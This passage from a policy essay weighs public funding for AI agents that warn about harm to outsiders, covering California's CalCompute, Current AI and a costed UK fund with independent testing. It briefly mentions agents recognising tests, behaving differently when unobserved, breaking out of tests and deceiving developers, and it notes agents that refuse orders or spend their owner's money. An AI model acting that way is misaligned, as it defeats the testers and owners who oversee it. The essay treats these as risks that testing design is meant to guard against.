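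The largest risk, as Vincent and colleagues say, is that a public model will be uncompetitive and therefore irrelevant. A provider can reduce this risk by adapting models that others have released. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, estimated in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that the best downloadable models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. The University of California, San Diego has taken this approach with TritonGPT, which other campuses have used to develop their own chatbots. The university's head of AI strategy considers such models adequate for the vast majority of users, according to CalMatters' *Why California’s universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026).

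But even San Diego also offers its users commercial models, and in November 2026 the University of California announced another agreement with OpenAI. The colleges that want their own systems mention cost, control over data and the ability to track energy and water use, but not the models' values. A college that adapts DeepSeek or Llama also gets the dispositions the developer trained into the model, unless somebody pays to change them.

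### CalCompute and shared computing

Training and testing models takes computing power that few universities can afford. CalCompute is California's plan for a public computing cluster. It first appeared in an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *If California actually wants to lead on AI*. It became law in September 2025 as part of another AI safety bill.

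The statute, which the legal site Counsel Stack reproduces, creates a consortium to design a cluster for AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable". Of its 14 members, four come from universities and laboratories, four are technology experts, three represent labour organisations and three represent groups such as ethicists and consumer advocates. This is a broader mix than the Alignment Project's board of advisers. However, the head of one state agency appoints eight of the 14, the academics and the technologists, and the consortium dissolves once it has reported.

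The law takes effect only when the legislature provides money for it, and it does not appear to have done so. For the agency responsible, the Assembly Budget Committee's *Floor Report of the 2026-27 Budget* (2026) includes $4 million a year for an education laboratory but nothing for CalCompute. Under the law, the preferred location for the cluster is the University of California. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *Changes in University of California General Fund Spending* (2026) lists $5 million for stadium lighting at Berkeley but no money for CalCompute. The consortium's report is due on 1 January 2027. In August 2026, the state's register of reports, the Government Operations Agency's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, showed no filing.

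The universities have been building something similar without the statute. SDSC (2026), the supercomputer centre in San Diego, reported that a shared network called CENIC AIR had hardware at more than 20 campuses by March. The centre estimated that fewer than 3.5% of California's colleges could afford the staff to run their own AI systems. The community colleges have asked the state for $21 million next year to build a more independent AI network.

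Shared computing would help researchers who study altruism, but it would help everyone else just as much. Its effect on values depends on the rule for allocating time on the machines, which California's law leaves to the report. A funder who wants a particular kind of research has to reserve computing time for it.

### Current AI and mixed money

Current AI, a non-profit launched at a summit in Paris in February 2025, combines public and private money. France was the main government behind it. Eight other countries backed it at the start, including Germany, Kenya and Chile, according to Fortune (2025). Its other funders include the Ford and MacArthur foundations, Google DeepMind and Salesforce.

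By July 2026 the commitments had passed $400 million, and Current AI hoped to mobilise $2.5 billion over five years. It had started spending the money only in June. The Next Web's *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* (2026) reports first grants of $3.2 million, less than 1% of the commitments, to four organisations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon. They are working on data for African languages, tools that keep Indigenous communities' data in their territory, and ways to audit AI systems. That month Current AI also launched Alpha Chat, an open-source chatbot that ten organisations assembled in seven weeks.

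Ayah Bdeir, who runs Current AI, says scale is not always the right measure. She has a point about languages, since a modest grant can do a lot for a language that no company has reason to serve. Scale matters more for altruistic AI, because a few thousand agents that notice polluted rivers would make no difference to nearly all rivers.

No single election can redirect a mixed fund, which gives it an advantage over a national one, but the same independence makes it hard to hold to account. Current AI promised "robust frameworks for transparency, auditing, and public engagement" in its launch statement (2025), but a voter in Nairobi or Lyon who dislikes its priorities cannot vote it out. The field is also small. Joshua Tan, who helped write the 2023 case for public AI, is now chief technology officer of Current AI, according to InnovateUS's *What is Public and Democratic AI and Why it Matters*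 (2026).

### A £100 million programme

Suppose Parliament creates an arm's-length fund with £100 million to spend over five years. The figures below are illustrative.

| Purpose | Budget |
|---|---|
| Research grants | £40 million |
| Adoption | £20 million |
| Independent testing | £15 million |
| Computing | £15 million |
| Administration, objections and reviews | £7 million |
| Citizens' assembly and surveys | £3 million |

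The research budget would pay for about 89 grants of the Alignment Project's average size.

Parliament writes the mandate into the law that creates the fund. The fund may pay for methods that make AI agents notice serious harm to people other than their users and warn about it, with little burden on the user. This is far less than Hinton or Forethought wants. It excludes AI mothers and agents that refuse orders or spend their owner's money. But most taxpayers could probably accept it, and applicants would no longer have to present a proposal about the mill as research on security or awareness. A new minister would also find the mandate harder to change than a call for proposals written by officials. The drawback is that legislation can take a year or more, and AI changes faster than that. If somebody discovers a safe way to build a more ambitious kind of altruism, the fund cannot pay for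 it until Parliament amends the law.

### What the assembly decides and what the experts decide

An assembly of about 100 residents, chosen by lot, meets before the first call for proposals and again in the third year. It decides whose welfare counts, what an agent should do in a few dozen hard cases, and how much annoyance users should put up with. A panel of specialists decides which methods to fund. Both groups have to work on some questions, such as false alarms.

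Suppose 100 of every 10,000 jobs would seriously harm an outsider, and an agent correctly warns about 90 of them. The usefulness of its warnings depends on how often it also objects to the 9,900 harmless jobs.

| False alarms per 100 harmless jobs | Correct warnings | False warnings | Share of warnings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| 0.9 | 90 | 89 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 90 | 20 | 82% |

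If an agent raised false alarms on only 2% of harmless jobs, more than two-thirds of its warnings would still be wrong, and the mill's manager would soon stop reading them. The assembly might decide, without needing any statistics, that at least half of all warnings should be correct. The panel then works out that the agent may raise at most about 0.9 false alarms per 100 harmless jobs, and looks for methods that can meet that limit. If the panel thinks the target is impossible, it cannot quietly lower it, but has to publish its reasons and go back to the assembly.

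This division stops engineers from settling a moral question with a technical setting. It also gives the assembly actual authority, which most such exercises have lacked. Krasodomski (2023), in *From risk to revolution*, observed that the methods of the Taiwanese group vTaiwan had won praise but not spread widely.

Climate Assembly UK, with 108 members, cost about £520,000 in 2020, so £3 million comfortably pays for two meetings and a large survey to check whether other residents agree. The bigger drawback is delay, since no researcher gets any money until the assembly has finished. The members may also choose badly, for instance by ignoring foreigners because none are in the room. Advocates for people abroad, later generations and animals could speak at the assembly without a vote, but somebody has to choose the advocates.

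### Limits on company money

Companies may contribute, but no company may supply more than 3% of the fund, and all of them together no more than 10%. They don't score proposals or set their own terms. These limits are meant to prevent companies' interests from determining which subjects get money.

If a 3% limit had applied to the Alignment Project's £27 million, OpenAI could have given about £0.8 million instead of £5.6 million. The difference would have paid for about ten average grants.

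A limit on cash alone would be too easy to avoid. In October 2026, 11 partners promised $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the consortium for the Genesis Mission, an American government science programme. FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* also reports on a separate $293 million call for proposals that required large teams to include a private partner. Companies outnumbered universities, laboratories and non-profits among the winners. The British fund would therefore count credits as money, valued at the price it would otherwise have paid. It would also reserve £15 million for its own computing, so that researchers can test a company's product without having to borrow its machines.

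Advisers need a similar rule. An organisation could not apply while one of its leaders advised the fund. Because the field is small, the fund would sometimes lose its best adviser or its best applicant.

### Independent testing and publication

A separate body tests the finished products, with the name and standing instructions that a customer would add. It writes its own tests and keeps them secret while they are in use, to guard against suppliers training for them.

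Testing gets £15 million because good testing is expensive. In a test with 1,000 harmless jobs, an agent exactly at the limit would raise nine false alarms on average, but it could easily raise six or 12 by chance. With 10,000 jobs the average is 90, and chance matters much less. Each job needs a believable company, with invoices and emails, or the agent may recognise the test.

The fund publishes everything else: the calls, the scores, the failures and, if applicants agree, the rejected ideas. Anyone may use the methods free of charge. Without this rule, one company could take exclusive control of a discovery the fund had paid for. But some firms will not apply on these terms, particularly those whose investors expect to own the results. Publication also helps people who want to remove a disposition from an AI. The fund could hold back a dangerous result for a few months while developers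 prepared a defence, but if it did so for much longer it would become another secretive laboratory.

Keeping tests secret conflicts with making methods open. The testers could publish each set of tests a year after retiring it. Outsiders could then check the work, and the agents would already be facing different tests.

### A right to object

Without a formal way to object, people can only protest. According to CalMatters, about 4,000 people have signed a petition asking California State University to end its OpenAI contract, which runs through 2029.

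The World Bank offers a better model. Since 1993, people who believe one of its projects has harmed them have been able to ask an Inspection Panel to investigate, even though they are not the bank's clients. The panel reports its findings, and the bank's board decides what to do. The British fund could give the same right to anyone affected by a system it has paid for, including people abroad. An independent reviewer would have to answer each request within 60 days and could suspend payments for up to 90 more days, but could not cancel a grant.

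This would give the town below the mill a way to influence the programme, which it lacks in every case compared here. The mill's owners would gain one too. They could object to every project about rivers, and the reviewer would have to spend time on each objection.

### An expiry date

The fund closes after five years unless Parliament votes to renew it, though grants already signed run to their end. During those five years, ministers cannot shut it or change its mandate by themselves. The 2022 law that created Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency similarly barred ministers from dissolving it for ten years.

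The early protection would prevent another case in which the second round never happens. The expiry date guards against a programme that survives because nobody bothers to end it, or that keeps a respectable name while a later government fills its board with allies. But five years is short for research. Good staff will start looking for other jobs in the fourth year, and applicants will avoid ideas that need ten years.

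### Paying for adoption

The fund spends £15 million on payments to developers who make the warnings a default, and £5 million on help for small organisations.

The payments follow a precedent from medicine. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion to top up the price of pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Manufacturers received the extra money only for vaccines that met a set standard. Similarly, the testing body would confirm that an agent met the assembly's target before the fund paid the developer, so developers would not be paid for merely advertising an agent as kind.

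Fifteen million pounds can buy little. If the default costs each user £2 a year, the money compensates 7.5 million users for one year. If it costs 20p, the money compensates the same number for ten years, which is another reason to favour methods that hardly inconvenience anyone. Some of the money would also pay developers for what they were going to do anyway.

Small organisations have a different problem, since a town council or a family-owned mill may have nobody who can set up an agent properly. Brundage and Bryson proposed an AI extension service, modelled on the public advisers who bring new farming methods to farmers. Its staff would help charities, local governments and small firms use AI, and could influence ethical standards as they did so. In a related Canadian project, Mozilla and the research institute Mila are building a free package, with government support, that lets an organisation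 run open models on its own machines. Such a package could include the warnings from the start.

Government departments could add to the demand by buying agents that pass the test. Krasodomski expects public purchasing to create a market for trustworthy AI, because a tool that decides asylum cases has to meet higher standards than one that recommends videos. As with the American purchasing rule, though, the next government could drop the requirement.

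### Funding only safety research

A critic could accept all these rules and still think the programme a mistake, arguing that governments should instead pay for research that keeps AI systems under control and let users choose the AI's values within the law. Almost everybody wants AI that does not attack power stations or deceive its developers, but people disagree about how much strangers' interests should count. Safety research also has to come first, because developers cannot train an AI to be kind until they can reliably train dispositions at all. And £100 million is nearly four times the Alignment Project's whole fund. Spending it on warnings about rivers while AI agents are breaking out of their tests could look like neglecting a more urgent problem.

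The choice between the altruism programme and safety research depends largely on numbers that nobody has. Suppose the programme would bring benefits worth £300 million, and a catastrophe caused by AI would cost £1 trillion. Safety research would then be the better use of the money if it cut the chance of the catastrophe by more than 0.03 percentage points, since 0.03% of £1 trillion is £300 million. No experiment can measure so small a change in the chance of something that has never happened, and the estimate of the programme's benefits is no more certain. A reader who thinks the risk is large and research effective will still find a reduction of that size easy to believe.

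The proposal to leave values to users is weaker than the case for safety. It works for tone, politics and religion, where a person's choice mostly affects herself, but it fails at the mill, where the manager's choice affects the town. Defenders would answer that laws should prevent such harms, and they may reasonably think that the harms no law foresees are too rare or too vague to justify a programme.

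The two sides agree on more of the budget than this suggests. Both need to know whether an agent behaves the same way when it doesn't suspect a test, and need testers who take no money from companies. A doubtful government could start with the £15 million for testing and find out how often the agents already on sale mention the town unprompted. If they nearly always do, it can spend the other £85 million on safety.
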